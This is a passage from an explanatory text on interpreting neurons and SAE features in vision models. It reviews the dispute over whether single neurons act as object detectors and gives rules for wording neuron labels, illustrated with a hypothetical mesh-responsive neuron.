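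None of these studies counted false positives for neurons and SAE features on the same images with the same kind of labels. Such a comparison would need to match the units by how often they fire, since a unit that fires on fewer images will usually have fewer false positives, whatever it represents. For now, SAE features are reasonable to try when a neuron is hard to describe, but their labels need the same checks as neuron labels.

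### The dispute over single neurons

Zhou and colleagues concluded that reliable object detectors emerge inside a network trained only on scenes, and argued that one network can therefore recognise edges, textures, objects and scenes without a separate output for each. Mu and Andreas report that the better a formula fitted a neuron, the more often the network was right when that neuron fired. The correlation was a modest 0.31, and neurons with good labels may simply fire on easier scenes. Mu and Andreas also point out that a neuron's output is part of the unmodified network, whereas a trained combination of neurons may owe some of its success to the training.

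Gale and colleagues found that no hidden neuron qualified as an "object detector" once they counted all the images that activated it. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching SAE features, similarly says that interpretable hidden units are the exception.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from LLaVA, a newer kind of model that answers questions about images. They had GPT-4o describe LLaVA's neurons, then used a second program to predict from each description where in an image the neuron would be active. For neurons that respond mainly to images, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.160 with the real activations. Descriptions based on random images, rather than the images that activated the neuron most strongly, did almost as well, at 0.140. The second program may be partly responsible for the poor predictions,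 because it could only mark a region as fully active or inactive.

Fong and Vedaldi argue that it usually takes many neurons to represent a concept, and that each neuron helps represent several concepts. One reason they give is that they had 682 concepts to locate and AlexNet's fifth layer has only 256 neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron.

The positions use different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. The counts by Gale and colleagues are strong evidence against treating a neuron's firing as proof that an object is present. But the researchers tested neurons against object classes, and a neuron that responded perfectly to mesh would fail as a detector of nets, fences or windows, even though its behaviour would be easy to predict.

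A concept can also be spread over several neurons that each have a clear meaning. A network could represent a volleyball net through one neuron for mesh, another for sports halls and others for players. Fong and Vedaldi can reply that the neurons in most combinations have less clear meanings, and the low correlations for automatic labels support them. So neither a few well-described neurons nor a good combination can show whether neuron 465 is a useful unit to name. It is if "mesh" predicts its weak and moderate activations on new images as well as its strong ones. If the description works only for the top few dozen patches, it is better to study a combination or an SAE feature.

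### Wording the label

The wording should let another researcher predict what the neuron will do and see how far the evidence goes. A few rules follow from the cases above:

- Name the feature whose removal lowered the activation, even if every strong image shows the same object.
- Use OR only for triggers that work separately, and add AND NOT only after testing it on new images.
- Write "fires on" or "responds to". "Detects" suggests that firing is good evidence of the thing, which requires a high predictive value.
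- Give the network, layer, threshold and probe set, along with the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for look-alikes.
- If the label covers only strong activations, say so.

For the invented neuron, and assuming that the edits had confirmed the role of the lines, the label could read: "Responds to mesh. At the strict threshold, fires on 60% of photographs with nets, 80% with other grids and about 0.1% with neither." (The last figure is 95 out of 98,500.)

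None of these tests has been run on neuron 465, so its label has to be more cautious: "Some patches that strongly activate this neuron show the edge of a volleyball net, and others show grid-like textures. Mesh may be the common feature. The neuron may respond to balls in the air, but this is unconfirmed."
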